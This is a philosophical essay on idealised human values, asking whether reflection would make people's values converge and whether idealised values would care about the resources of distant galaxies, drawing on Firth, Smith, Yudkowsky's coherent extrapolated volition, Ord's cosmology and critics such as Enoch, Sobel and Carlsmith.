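# Idealised human values: whether they converge, and whether they would care about galaxies

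## What idealised values are, and how much matter is in question

Idealised values are the values a person or group would hold after some specified improvement in their knowledge, reasoning or character. Philosophers have used them as a standard of what is good, and people who think about the far future have used them to ask what a wiser civilisation would do with the resources of space. The idea grows out of ordinary cases. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, describes a man called Fred who wants a diamond and faces two closed boxes, A and B. Fred guesses that the diamond is in A and asks for that box, but the diamond is in B. A friend who knows this and hands him A has done what Fred said, but it would be odd to call that helping him, because Fred would have asked for B if he had known where the diamond was.

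An idealisation procedure is a specified way of improving a person's information, reasoning or character, whose output counts as what the person would value. Fred's procedure has one step, which is to tell him where the diamond is. The procedures in the philosophical literature have more steps, and nearly all of them require full information, meaning that the person knows and vividly grasps every relevant fact. A smoker can know the death rates for lung cancer without vividly grasping them, because he has never pictured a patient's last months, and some people who do picture them want something different afterwards. Most procedures also require consistency. Someone who would rather live in Lisbon than Rome, Rome than Vienna, and Vienna than Lisbon has to give up one of those preferences before anyone can say where she wants to live. Many procedures also remove desires that the person would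 prefer not to have, such as a gambler's craving for the casino.

Other ingredients of idealisation are time to reflect and debate. In long reflection, the person thinks for as long as it takes, often with the aim of reaching reflective equilibrium, a stable state in which her particular judgements and general principles fit together because she has adjusted each in light of the other. Some writers add a debate among copies of her in which, for example, a thousand duplicates read different books, argue, and then vote. Nobody can run such a procedure today, so it is a thought experiment about what the result would be.

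Telling Fred about box B corrects his choice of means without changing his goal. Removing the gambler's craving, or choosing which of the three city preferences to drop, changes what the person wants. Some person or rule must determine which desires to drop, and critics of idealisation ask what could justify that choice.

Procedures also differ in how far they take a person from his starting point, which Yudkowsky calls distance. The Fred who knows about box B is so close to the real one that people say "Fred wants box B". Yudkowsky then supposes that Fred is a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of artificial intelligence, and asks what Fred would want the code of a benevolent one to look like. To answer, Fred would need years of schooling and new skills, would have to learn to ask new moral questions, and might need a better brain. Yudkowsky expects that different possible future versions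 of Fred would probably write different programs. Even so, some of Fred's present wishes are relevant. He would not want anyone to cover the solar system in paperclips, though he has never seen a paperclip. The question of what Fred would want done with a galaxy ten billion light years away also involves a large distance in Yudkowsky's sense, because most people have no settled opinion about it that more information could correct.

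### From the ideal observer to the whole species

The modern literature starts with Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), which proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine them vividly, has no stake or passion in the matter, reasons consistently and is otherwise normal. Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), applied the idea to the individual's own desires. He called a desire rational if it survives "cognitive psychotherapy", in which the person repeatedly and vividly brings the relevant available information to mind.

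Peter Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, treated the idealised self as an adviser, defining a person's good as what a fully informed version of him would want his actual self to want. In Railton's example, a traveller named Lonnie feels ill and craves milk, but a version of Lonnie who knew that he was dehydrated would want the real Lonnie to want clear fluids instead. David Lewis (1989), in *Dispositional Theories of Value*, held that a value is whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to be desiring to desire it, and ideal conditions to be the fullest imaginative acquaintance with it. People can disagree about whose responses the "we" includes.

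Yudkowsky was asking what goal to give a very powerful artificial intelligence, and he extended the idea to everyone alive. Under his proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), the AI would act on what humanity would want, where people's idealised wishes agree. In 2004 he was already writing about a future with galaxies for cities and up to octillions of lives.

Idealising a whole species takes more decisions than idealising one person, such as Lonnie. Someone has to choose whether to idealise each member alone or in the others' company, and then decide what happens when the results differ. The rule could be a majority vote, unanimity, or giving each person a share of the resources. Two people who accept the same account of what Lonnie would want can still disagree about each of these choices.

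It also matters what the values are about. Some concern a person's own life, as in the case of Lonnie's fluids or a wish for health, friends or a house by the sea. The same person may also have values about the world as a whole, such as caring whether animals suffer in a country she will never visit, or whether anything beautiful exists after her death. An idealised person could have strong views of one kind and hardly any of the other. Either kind could in principle give someone a reason to care about distant galaxies. He might want their energy for an enormously long life, or think it good or bad that certain things happen there whether or not he ever sees them.

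### Two jobs for idealisation

Moral realism is the view that there are moral truths independent of anyone's attitudes, and anti-realism denies this. Both camps use idealisation, but for different purposes. Realists can treat an idealised person's opinion as good evidence about value, though it could still be wrong. Idealising subjectivism is the view that something is valuable relative to a person *because* an idealised version of that person would value it, so there is no further fact about value for the idealised opinion to get wrong. These labels are not always used consistently. Railton called his own theory realism because there are facts about what people would want.

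MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, a series of essays on how good the long-run future could be, suggests that where a realist speaks of the correct moral view, an anti-realist can speak of the preferences she would have after some ideal reflective process. This works for many purposes, but it obscures a difference in how much agreement each side should expect. MacAskill grants that a reader's sympathy for realism or anti-realism might affect her view of whether people will agree. If there is a moral truth and careful thinkers tend to find it, their views should tend to converge. An anti-realist doesn't have this reason to expect agreement and has to look for one in human psychology.

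### The size of the reachable universe

The Milky Way contains perhaps 100 to 400 billion stars. Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, estimates that signals or ships leaving Earth now could in principle affect about 20 billion galaxies, which lie within 16.5 billion light years and hold between 10²¹ and 10²³ stars. (He calculates 17.5 billion galaxies but rounds the number because the density of galaxies is uncertain.) If even the low count of stars were divided equally among the eight billion or so people alive, each would get more than 100 billion, comparable to the number in the Milky Way.

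The observable universe is much larger, with a radius of 46.4 billion light years and, by Ord's figures, about 400 billion galaxies. Less than 5% of the galaxies we can see are ones we could ever affect.

The expansion of space limits which galaxies we can reach. Gravity binds the Milky Way to the 54 other galaxies of the Local Group, so those will stay within reach, but the space between the Local Group and everything else keeps growing. Under the standard cosmological model, ΛCDM, a constant "dark energy" speeds up this growth, towards a rate at which distances between unbound galaxies double every 12 billion years. The galaxies are like marks on a stretching map. A beam of light travels the same number of miles each year, but those miles cover less and less of the map. Once the doubling rate is reached, the beam covers half as much of the map in each 12-billion-year leg as in the one before.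 Since the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … never exceeds 2, the beam can never get farther across the map than twice the length of its first leg.

Let a(t) be the size of space at time t relative to its size today. A light beam that leaves now can cover, in today's distances, at most the integral of c/a(t) from now to the infinite future, where c is the speed of light. If space were already doubling in size steadily every 12 billion years, that integral would be 12/ln 2, or about 17.3 billion light years. Ord also accounts for the effect matter still has on the expansion, and gets 16.5 billion.

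A beam that leaves a year later reaches about one light year less far. Volume goes with the cube of the radius, so the year costs about one part in 5 billion of the total, or roughly three galaxies. Ord works out the losses for longer delays:

| Delay before setting out | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
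| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
| 150 billion years | all but the 55 galaxies of the Local Group |

The three galaxies lost with each year of delay are a tiny fraction of those within reach, which matters for anyone who wants humanity to reflect before it acts. A civilisation that spent a million years working out its values before it launched anything would lose about one galaxy in 5,000. On Ord's reckoning, a year's delay is worthwhile if it improves the civilisation's chance of success, or the quality of what it does in each galaxy, by one part in 5 billion.

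These figures are upper limits. The reachable universe is the sphere of galaxies that a civilisation starting from Earth could in principle still travel to, and reaching all of it would require ships that move at almost the speed of light. At a tenth of that speed, the radius shrinks to a tenth and the volume to a thousandth, which leaves something like 20 million galaxies. Below about 0.2% of light speed, a ship may not escape the Milky Way. Dark matter and the thin gas between galaxies make up 98% of the matter, and a civilisation may never find a way to use either. Other civilisations, if there are any, might have reached some of the rest first.

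The cosmology could also be wrong. Ord sorts the alternatives by w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density, which is exactly −1 in ΛCDM. If w is between −1 and −1/3, expansion still accelerates and the number of reachable galaxies is still finite. If w is above −1/3, there is no such limit, although most matter may decay before anyone arrives to use it. If w is below −1, expansion eventually tears apart galaxies, planets and atoms.

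*ΛCDM* (2025), a paper on the standard model, describes recent evidence at three to four sigma that dark energy varies over time. Physicists usually want five sigma before they claim a discovery. The evidence combines distances that the DESI galaxy survey measured from more than 20 million galaxies with observations of the Big Bang's afterglow and of exploding stars. In the best-fitting version, w has been rising and goes on to large positive values, which would mean that dark energy fades away, but *ΛCDM* also warns that the formula behind this fit has shortcomings. A fit to light from the past is also weak evidence about the next hundred billion years. According to Quanta Magazine's *What Makes Up the Cosmos?* (2026), the final results of another long galaxy survey do not quite fit the leading theory either. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, mentions an eventual collapse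 of the universe as a remote possibility. The standard model's figure of 20 billion galaxies is reasonable to work with for now.

### Linear and satiable preferences

Whether 20 billion galaxies are worth much more than one depends on how a person values additional resources. Under a linear preference, twice the resources are always twice as good. Someone who wants as many happy lives as possible, and assumes that every galaxy can support the same number, would value 20 billion galaxies 20 billion times as much as one. They would trade a guaranteed galaxy for any chance greater than one in 20 billion of getting them all.

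A satiable preference is one that a limited amount of resources satisfies almost completely. Suppose a man's satisfaction with n star systems is n/(n + 1). One system gives him half the maximum satisfaction, and 99 systems give him 99% of it. All the other stars in the reachable universe, at least 10²¹ of them, together add only the last 1%. He would therefore choose 99 systems for certain over a 98% chance of getting everything. The woman with the linear preference would regard that choice as giving up nearly all the available value.

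Many preferences fit neither description. If every doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, more is always better, but going from one star to 10²¹ stars is only about 70 doublings. One person can also have several kinds of preference, such as satiable wishes for her own life and a linear wish about the world.

In *How many lives does the future hold*, Newberry describes an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, intended to be extremely conservative, that assumes an average of one billion lives per star system per century. If each star counts as one system, the low figure of 10²¹ stars gives 10³⁰ lives per century. Someone who values lives linearly will therefore think that a peaceful and prosperous solar system, with no one living beyond it, achieves almost none of what was possible. MacAskill similarly argues that the gap between today's world and a common-sense utopia might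 be very small compared with the gap between that utopia and the best feasible futures, though the man who is happy with 99 star systems has no reason to see it that way.

### Authority, convergence and scale

Discussions of idealised values often treat three separate questions as one. The question of authority is whether people have a reason to want what idealised versions of themselves would want. The question of convergence, meaning agreement in values reached from different starting points or by different procedures, is whether equally good ways of idealising people would lead to the same values. The question of scale is whether most people, once idealised, would care what happens to the matter in distant galaxies.

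Idealised values could have authority without converging. An idealising subjectivist can accept that Anna's idealised values give Anna reasons and Ben's give Ben reasons, even if the two sets have very little in common. Convergence wouldn't be enough to give idealised values authority, either. If everybody who studied a certain body of argument for long enough stopped caring about their own children, a critic could fairly say that the arguments had triggered a weakness in human minds, and a moral realist could say that everybody had converged on a mistake.

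Whether idealised values would care about galaxies is a separate question from whether they converge or have any authority. Humanity might converge on wanting health, good company and a few thousand interesting years each, and leave the galaxies unused without regret. Or nearly everyone might come to care intensely about the galaxies but disagree about what to do with them. Anna might want them full of happy minds, while Ben might value them as wilderness and want them left alone. Someone who denies that idealised values have any authority can still want to know which of these would happen, because people will act on the values they hold after reflection.

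An answer to one question can still be evidence about another. A realist who believes reflection tracks moral truth should expect a good deal of convergence, and persistent disagreement among careful thinkers ought to worry her. But even if they all agreed, she would have to look at what they agreed on to learn whether it called for one solar system or 20 billion galaxies.

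## The view that reflection reveals a shared human standard

The main reason to think that idealised values are a real standard is that people make mistakes about what they want, and it is hard to say what these are mistakes about unless there is something the person would want after correcting them. Fred's request for the wrong box was a mistake of fact, the simplest of eight kinds of error that idealisation seems to explain. The other seven are poor self-knowledge, failure to follow an argument through, failure of imagination, weakness of will, incoherence, inconsistency and vicious desire.

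A medical student thinks she loves surgery, but she mostly loves impressing her father, and she would leave if she realised it. A voter supports a war knowing that it will kill people, then turns against it after a week in a military hospital. A patient refuses a painful operation that would save his life, but wishes he could make himself agree. A woman prefers Lisbon to Rome, Rome to Vienna, and Vienna to Lisbon. She would pay a few euros for each swap of tickets, and after three swaps she would be holding the ticket she started with.

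Arguments can change what a person thinks is good in itself. Suppose a man believes that the best world is the one with the highest average happiness. Someone points out that if everyone were in agony, adding a million people in slightly milder agony would, by his principle, improve the world. If he then gives up the principle, it seems natural to say that it never captured what he cared about.

Inconsistency is harder to resolve, as an example from the philosopher Peter Singer shows. Many people think that it is wrong to let a child drown in a pond to save an expensive suit, that it is fine to buy such a suit when the money could save a child abroad, and that distance makes no moral difference. They have to give up at least one of these judgements. If they decide that distance does matter, they can keep buying suits, but not if they decide that buying them is wrong. A person may not know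 which judgement he would give up until he has thought about it.

Yudkowsky describes a man, Fred, who has a vicious desire and poor self-knowledge. Fred decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people, but this is a rationalisation of his hatred for Steve. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing. He hopes to become someone who hates nobody, and this hope would grow stronger over the years. If his hatred faded, he would be horrified by the plan. Yudkowsky concludes that helping Fred, in the sense that matters, does not include helping him kill Steve.

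Someone who thinks a person's values are just whatever she wants at the moment can say only that the student wanted one thing in May and another in June. A moral realist can explain some of the cases better, as failures to see what is really good. That may be right about the war, but the student who leaves surgery has learned what she wants, not a moral truth about surgery.

### Smith's argument from talk about reasons

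These cases support the idea that each person has a standard, but Anna's could still differ from Ben's. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that when people talk about reasons, they assume a single standard for everybody. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (2024), Smith explains where he now thinks that argument went wrong.

Smith wanted to reconcile three claims that seem to conflict: that morality is objective, that moral judgements have some necessary connection to motivation, and that, as David Hume held, action requires a desire as well as a belief. Hubin explains in *Converging on values* that Smith's solution depends on distinguishing two kinds of reason. A motivating reason comes from desires the person has now, while a normative reason, which justifies an action, comes from the desires that a fully rational version of her would have about what the actual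 person does. Smith's fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, is free of physical and emotional disturbance, and has a set of desires that is as coherent and unified as possible.

Smith inferred from the way people argue about reasons that our concept of a reason presupposes that fully rational people would converge in what they want people to do in any given circumstances. If fully rational people wanted different things, Anna's claim that "there is a reason to keep this promise" would mean that an idealised Anna would want it kept, and Ben's denial would mean that an idealised Ben wouldn't. Both could be right, so they would not really be disagreeing. Nathan Howard, writing in the same journal issue as Smith, compares this to etiquette, where one culture can call an act rude and another can call it polite without either making a mistake about its own code.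 But people who argue about reasons take themselves to be arguing about one thing. In Smith's example, a woman says she has a reason to take a holiday. A man thinks he would have no reason to take one in her circumstances, even counting her preferences as part of those circumstances, and concludes that she is wrong about her reasons.

This is a claim about what people assume, and the assumption could be false. Sobel (1999), in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, therefore separates the claim in Smith's book that there are normative reasons only if fully rational creatures would converge from the claim that we can be fairly confident they would. Sobel argues that Smith justified neither. Anyone who accepts the first and rejects the second has to conclude that nobody has any normative reasons. Copp (1997), in *Belief, reason, and motivation*, rejects an earlier step, the claim that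 what we have reason to do is what we would desire if we were fully rational.

To make morality objective, Smith also required convergence among all possible rational beings. If everyone alive wanted only for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible, they would agree completely, but Smith thought their agreement would be an accident, because there could have been people who wanted only something else. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* points out how demanding this requirement is. The philosopher Gilbert Harman had described a successful criminal who does not care about his victims. If Smith's condition requires unanimity, one fully rational criminal of that kind would defeat it.

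It is unclear what agreement would mean here. Howard imagines two runners who each want to win a race. In one sense they want the same thing, but only one can have it. Smith accepts that parents have special reasons to look after their own children, so his fully rational parents would have desires of the same form about different children. Howard proposes that what everyone finds desirable is an aim described from the agent's own point of view, such as looking after *my* child. This preserves the claim that they agree, but they can still be rivals. If everyone's idealised values included securing a galaxy for their own descendants, they would have converged in Howard's sense and would still fight over the galaxies.

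### What Smith gave up

In 1994, Smith saw good reason to expect convergence. He held that rational people's desires follow their beliefs about what is desirable, and that arguments change those beliefs. He expected the arguments to improve and opinions to converge as religious thinking lost influence and people became better at critical thinking.

Smith now thinks that this reasoning was circular, and he credits Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath with pointing this out. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, who study each other's premises and reject them for reasons they each find satisfactory. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, who wants as much welfare in the world as possible, and Shcanlon ends up a contractualist, who wants people to live by principles they can justify to one another. To say that Shinger started from bad premises, Smith would already have to know which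 premises are good, and he was relying on convergence to establish that. In the book he had accused such holdouts of groupthink or intellectual arrogance. He now admits that he could not define either fault without assuming which premises are good, and that his attempt to show that anything is desirable in this sense failed.

He has since replaced it with a narrower argument. A good parasite is one that lives well off its host, and Smith thinks there is a similar standard for agents, meaning beings who act on desires and beliefs. The better an agent is, the more reliably it does what it has reason to do. But a person's desires change, so he may wreck plans he will have later, and other people may get in his way. Both threats shrink if everyone wants all agents to have the ability to learn and pursue their aims, and also wants not to interfere with anyone who is doing so. Smith concludes that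 every possible ideal agent has these two desires.

The argument leaves it unclear why selfishness makes a man a worse agent if he is surrounded by considerate people, since he still benefits from their consideration. Smith responds by stipulating that ideal agents live among other ideal agents, which his critics need not accept. He says that even if the argument works, it leaves the content and weight of the two desires extremely vague. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) presents the result as two moral principles that people must weigh against each other, one similar to a duty-based principle and the other to a principle of promoting good outcomes.

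He now thinks it was wrong to expect agreement outside those principles. Ideal agents may live in very different ways, depending on the desires they happen to have. Two of them could be equally committed to helping and not interfering, yet have opposite plans for an empty galaxy.

### How coherent extrapolated volition handles disagreement

CEV can work with much less agreement than Smith's original theory, because it is a procedure for acting on whatever agreement there turns out to be. Yudkowsky's imagined AI would model each living person in as much detail as it needed and estimate how that person's wishes would change under four improvements:

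- They would know more, as when Fred learns where the diamond is.
- They would think faster or better. Someone planning to reach a banana with an elaborate system of ropes and sticks might see, after another week's thought, that three ropes and a teddy bear would do.
- They would be more like the people they wish they were, as when Fred loses his hatred of Steve.
- They would have grown up further together, since people normally form their values in company, and someone who made every decision alone in a padded cell would be a poor guide to what humans want.

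The procedure also takes into account people's wishes about how it should work. If Fred would not want the AI to count one of his cravings, the AI leaves it out.

Yudkowsky names two ways the estimates can go wrong. *Spread* is unpredictability, as when the AI can predict only a 30% chance that a person will want a banana tomorrow. *Muddle* is self-contradiction, as when the person would refuse the banana if he got it and complain if he didn't. Wishes are *coherent* when many people's extrapolated wishes strongly agree, with little spread or muddle and no strong opposition. Strength matters as well as numbers, so a mild, muddled preference held by 60% of humanity might lose to a strong, clear one held by 10%.

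Where people's future wishes are unpredictable, the AI is supposed to leave options open until they decide. If those wishes as a whole are too chaotic to interpret, a young AI should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, or shut itself down, rather than guess.

Preventing something takes less agreement than bringing it about. Yudkowsky imagines an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would place enormous value on cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. He doesn't think this would be a good reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake today, though it probably would be a reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

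Frank Jackson, writing in the same journal issue as Smith, gives an example that supports this caution, though he meant it as a problem for Smith's book. A doctor can give her patient drug A, B or C. She knows that B will probably cure him partly. She also knows that one of A and C will cure him completely and the other will kill him, but she can't find out which. A is in fact the cure, so a version of her who knew all the facts would want her to give him A. Jackson thinks the real doctor ought to give him B. An AI that can only guess at humanity's idealised wishes is in a similar position.

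Yudkowsky doubted the weighting rules before he had finished the essay. If every change requires a compromise between opposing groups, people might never agree widely enough to replace a badly designed starting procedure. He therefore describes CEV as a way of asking people what procedure they want, which might be quite different from the one it starts with. This is also why he starts with one decision for the whole species. Humanity acting together could choose to give each person a separate share and let them follow their own idealised wishes, but people who started with separate shares would have no way to change the rules for how the shares interact.

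The majority's idealised wishes could be bad. Yudkowsky considers a world where only 20% of people are nice, even after reflection. The other 80% might vote to exclude that minority, or to let anyone with a computer create innocent minds and torture them. He calls this a real possibility but still refuses to write a list of rights into the starting procedure, because he expects he would get at least three out of ten wrong. He would let the programmers stop the AI before its final launch, or appoint a "Last Judge" who looks at the predicted outcome and answers only yes or no.

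Yudkowsky writes that coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) has no moral authority, and that a person who disagrees with it has no obligation to change her mind. He also thinks it quite unlikely that there is one grand moral theory for everyone to find. A later post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, describes the aim as overlaying the whole species' possible reflective equilibria and acting on whatever has the most coherent support. Whether there would be enough support to act on is an open question. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief of his tribe with a computer scientist who wants to know whether a large random board in Conway's Game of Life, a simple mathematical simulation, could end up empty. Even if, as a defender would say, the two men have the same curiosity and ambition in different surroundings, that is far from showing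 that they would want the same thing done with the world.

### Three grades of convergence

Smith's book required every possible rational being to agree, while CEV requires some overlap among humans. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse make a similar distinction in *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), an essay published by Forethought. They ask whether aliens and AI systems would reach the same ethical views as humans under the right conditions, or whether only beings with similar starting points would. A third possibility is that even humans' starting points are too far apart for them to agree.

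In that case, each person ends up somewhere different. Today's agreement would have to come from things that reflection removes or people outgrow, such as shared needs, shared ignorance and pressure to fit in. Two sisters who agree about almost everything at thirty would come to disagree over ten thousand years of thought, because small differences in temperament would keep affecting which arguments persuaded them.

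Alternatively, humans who reflect might agree because of quirks they share. Nearly everyone has some attachment to children, some sense of fairness and a taste for stories and play. Reflection would have to preserve these traits while removing the differences between a Calvinist and a hedonist. This is an odd combination, since arguments strong enough to make people give up the values they were raised with might also make them give up those peculiar to their species. A defender can answer that people with different upbringings constantly challenge each other's values, but no one lacks the human traits and so could challenge them in the same way. A critic will say that this is groupthink, because the shared traits would survive only for lack of anyone to question them.

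Agreement might also extend to some alien minds if there are moral truths that careful thinkers of any species tend to find and care about. It could also happen without such truths, if every species that lives in groups faces the same problems and comes to value the same solutions for their own sake. Facing the same problems may not be enough. If one species cared above all about carving mountains and another about leaving them untouched, both would probably forbid theft and promise-breaking, because neither could get much done otherwise. They would still go to war over mountains, even though they agreed about most of everyday morality.

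### Whether present agreement would last

Optimists about human agreement often start by pointing out that much moral disagreement is about facts. Two people who disagree about legalising euthanasia may both want to spare the dying pain and protect them from pressure, and differ only about what legalisation would lead to. In other disputes, one side has made a reasoning error that it would admit if someone pointed it out. Better advisers, human or artificial, could correct both kinds of error. The Forethought essay quotes Nick Bostrom's suggestion that the best human philosophers may be like dogs walking on their hind legs, barely able to do philosophy at all. If so, the slow progress of ethics is weak evidence about what better thinkers could settle.

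MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that advanced AI would remove many such errors, but reply that people who start from different views and trust different ways of reflecting could still end up far apart without making any mistake of fact or logic. Singer and Scanlon seem to be an example. MacAskill and Moorhouse add that people may not want an AI's advice. Politicians choose advisers who share their worldview and ask them how to put it into practice. A man may buy his partner a birthday present even if he suspects that, after countless years of reflection, he would no longer give her interests any special weight. These last two points are about whether people would act on their idealised values, so someone could accept both and still expect the values themselves to agree.

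Another argument for optimism is that people with very different worldviews already agree on the importance of health, wealth and freedom. According to Forethought, this agreement may not last, because such goods are useful for almost any aim. Someone who thinks only pleasure matters and someone who thinks what matters is getting what you want both want people to be healthy. While people still lack good medicine and money, the two can work together for decades. Once everyone is healthy and rich, the first may want to turn human life into undifferentiated bliss with hardly any desires left, which the second would regard as a disaster.

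The essay gives two further reasons to discount present agreement. First, people gain by conforming, and outward conformity can become real belief. The Mormon Church defended polygamy until the US government put it under intense pressure. In 1890 the church's president announced a revelation against plural marriage, and most Mormons now disapprove of it. Second, humans have done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement tells us little about whether they would agree after much more. Similarly, walkers who leave the same spot are close together after ten metres whichever way they go, even if they will be far apart after 100 miles.

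The history of moral opinion gives this view some support. Over the last few centuries many societies have turned against slavery and towards democracy and equal rights for women, and Yudkowsky hopes to extrapolate further growth of this kind. But MacAskill and Moorhouse point out that people with modern values will see any trend towards those values as progress. The trend could also have had causes that won't continue, such as the economic advantages of liberal societies. And much of it came about because mistreated groups protested and organised, which chickens and people who don't exist yet can't do.

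A defender of shared human values can answer some of these objections. People seem to value health and freedom for more than their usefulness. A rich woman with nothing left to buy would still object if someone else decided where she lived. The comparison with walkers assumes that they set off in random directions. If the ground slopes down to a valley, people who start far apart will meet at the bottom. Reflection might likewise lead people with different values to the same ones, and the comparison doesn't show whether it does.

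MacAskill and Moorhouse also ask for a lot of agreement, since they want to know whether people would converge closely enough to reach a future with most of the value it could have had, which they think is a narrow target. A defender can doubt that people would converge that closely and still claim that nearly everyone, on reflection, would object to a galaxy full of people in pain or a solar system covered in paperclips. CEV could act on that much agreement, because it requires less consensus to prevent an outcome than to bring one about. The man who is content with 99 star systems might think this protects almost everything he cares about, but the woman with the linear preference would still want to know what people will do with the other galaxies.

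## The view that no idealisation has special authority

In *Why Idealize?* (2005), the philosopher David Enoch asked what reason an idealising subjectivist could have for basing Anna's good on the values of an idealised Anna.

He compares her to a watch. If you want to know the time, it makes sense to check the battery and clean the mechanism, because a watch in good order is more likely to be right. But suppose the time were whatever your watch showed. A watch with a dying battery would then be as right as any other, and you would have no reason to fix it. Knowledge and vivid imagination seem to make Anna better at detecting value. A moral realist can recommend them for that reason, since she thinks there is something to detect. The subjectivist has no such reason to recommend them, because he thinks Anna's own responses make things valuable for her.

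Enoch thinks subjectivism naturally leads to a simpler view, on which Anna's good depends on what she wants now. Part of subjectivism's appeal is that a person's good is supposed to suit her as she is. But the simpler view absurdly implies that a man who asks for a glass because he thinks it holds gin would benefit from drinking it even if it holds petrol. Subjectivists idealise to avoid results like this, and Enoch calls the repair ad hoc. The right answers alone don't justify the repaired theory, because someone could construct many theories that give the same ones.

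David Lewis defended idealisation by pointing out that when we aren't sure whether something would be good for us, we ordinarily try to imagine it more fully. Enoch replies that most people are realists about value without having thought about it, so they do this in the hope of finding out what is really good. A subjectivist who thinks this realism is wrong can't use the habit as support. Enoch does allow that a subjectivist could call ordinary thinking about value confused and offer idealised desires as a replacement for it. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, points out that Lewis, Brandt and Railton all presented their theories in roughly this way, so Enoch's argument is less damaging than it first seems.

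### Facts about what an option is like

Sobel also answers the watch example directly. He agrees that an idealisation needs some independent facts to get right, but says they don't have to be facts about value. Suppose a woman wants to marry her high-school sweetheart and doesn't know that they would make each other miserable. There is already a fact about what the marriage would be like. She wants the marriage she imagines, but a version of her who knew the truth would be responding to the marriage as it would actually be.

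Sobel compares this to a careful test of which ice cream someone likes best. The testers might rinse her mouth between flavours, make sure she is equally hungry each time, and vary the order so that the taste of toothpaste doesn't always spoil the same flavour. They don't need to know which flavour should win, and they could run the test double-blind. Sobel adds that if philosophers had wanted to rig a standard to give the answers they already believed in, they would hardly have picked one whose results are so hard to know. He also doesn't think Anna must already have a desire for it to suit her. Visitors to a town who ask the locals where to eat don't feel that a taste they would acquire at the restaurant belongs to somebody else.

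This defence is too narrow to justify most of the procedures that philosophers have proposed. It gives a reason to tell the woman about the marriage, but not to remove the gambler's craving, since he may know exactly what an evening at the casino is like. It also doesn't help someone with circular preferences among three cities decide which preference to drop. The philosopher Dale Dorsey thinks that subjectivism does require idealised attitudes, though not in the way most subjectivists suppose. He argues that critics and defenders have both overlooked how different the roles of idealisation in a subjectivist theory can be. For example, information makes the woman's desire fit the thing she desires, while removing the craving makes the gambler's desires fit his idea of the person he should be, so a good argument for informing her may not justify removing his craving.

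### Whether one adviser could know every life

Sobel's defence works only if the idealised person can have what the philosopher Henry Sidgwick called a "perfect forecast", an accurate sense of what each option would be like to live through. Fifteen years earlier, in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994), Sobel had called the full-information approach unworkable and doubted that such a forecast was possible. One of his examples was a person who could have her first kiss with any of several people. Once she has experienced one of these kisses, she can't experience the others as someone who has never kissed anybody.

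Wiping her memory after each kiss would let her experience each one as a first kiss, but then she couldn't compare them. If she got all the memories back at the end, she would judge each kiss as someone who remembers dozens, which may be a poor way to appreciate any of them. Sobel, quoted in Murphy (1999), says the limitations that full information removes are part of what makes us value things as we do.

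The difficulty is worse for whole lives. Rosati (1995), in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good*, considers someone choosing between a religious life and a secular one, or between the arts and business, where either choice would change what the person loves and hates. Norlin (1995) explains in a review that eating liquorice ice cream doesn't change your tastes, but a life of close attention to other people develops sensibilities that a life of determined obtuseness would stifle. To appreciate both lives from the inside, an adviser would have to adapt so completely to each that she had no personality of her own with which to prefer one.

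Rosati also doubts that people would have a reason to listen to the adviser even if she could exist. Suppose a woman tells her friends all their faults and can't feel how much it hurts them. Her adviser has to be able to feel it, and so might want her to stop. But the woman may care no more about this than someone who hates chocolate cares that a chocolate-loving version of her would order the chocolate pie. Beaulieu's *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* partly answers Rosati by counting a person's ideals among the things that move her. This helps only if the woman would like to be more considerate, because the adviser is then appealing to something she already cares about.

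Loeb (1995) concludes that philosophers should abandon full-information theories, but Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that the adviser is very hard to imagine, not that she is impossible. He also notes that the objections apply only to theories that require the person to know everything about her options. A theory that required her to know only what she is capable of knowing might escape them. Ordinary comparisons don't seem to need a perfect adviser, since anyone can tell that a day reading in the garden beats a day with a broken leg. And if two equally well-informed versions of Anna disagree about whether she should be a nun or a stockbroker, perhaps neither life is better for her.

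### People have no written goal

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had treated idealising subjectivism as his best guess about the nature of value, but in 2021 he set out a broader argument against relying on it. He starts with an imaginary robot, Clippy, whose programmers wrote the goal of making paperclips in one place in its code. Engineers could make Clippy cleverer and better informed, then look there to check that the goal was still the same. They would not need to ask what an idealised Clippy would want, because they could read its goal in the code.

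Anna's beliefs, habits, wants and feelings are mixed up together, so nobody can hold her values fixed while improving everything else. The idealising subjectivist applies a procedure to the whole mixture and treats the result as her values. He therefore can't reject a procedure for changing her real values, because on his theory those are whatever the right procedure produces. Yet some procedures obviously don't count, such as surgery that rewires Anna's brain so that all she wants is to eat bricks.

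Giving someone full information would change them enormously, though it sounds much more respectable than surgery. A person who vividly grasped every fact would need far more memory than a human brain has. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy, and calls him galaxy Joe. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between microscopic mirrored machines, which compute something that no human has a concept for. He says it is a bit like happiness, compares it to abstract jazz, and thinks it probably isn't conscious. Ordinary Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies playing in the grass, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a terrible mistake.

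Joe knows that he would agree if he went through the same procedure, but he doesn't know whether it would show him something precious or turn him into an alien who happened to start out as Joe.

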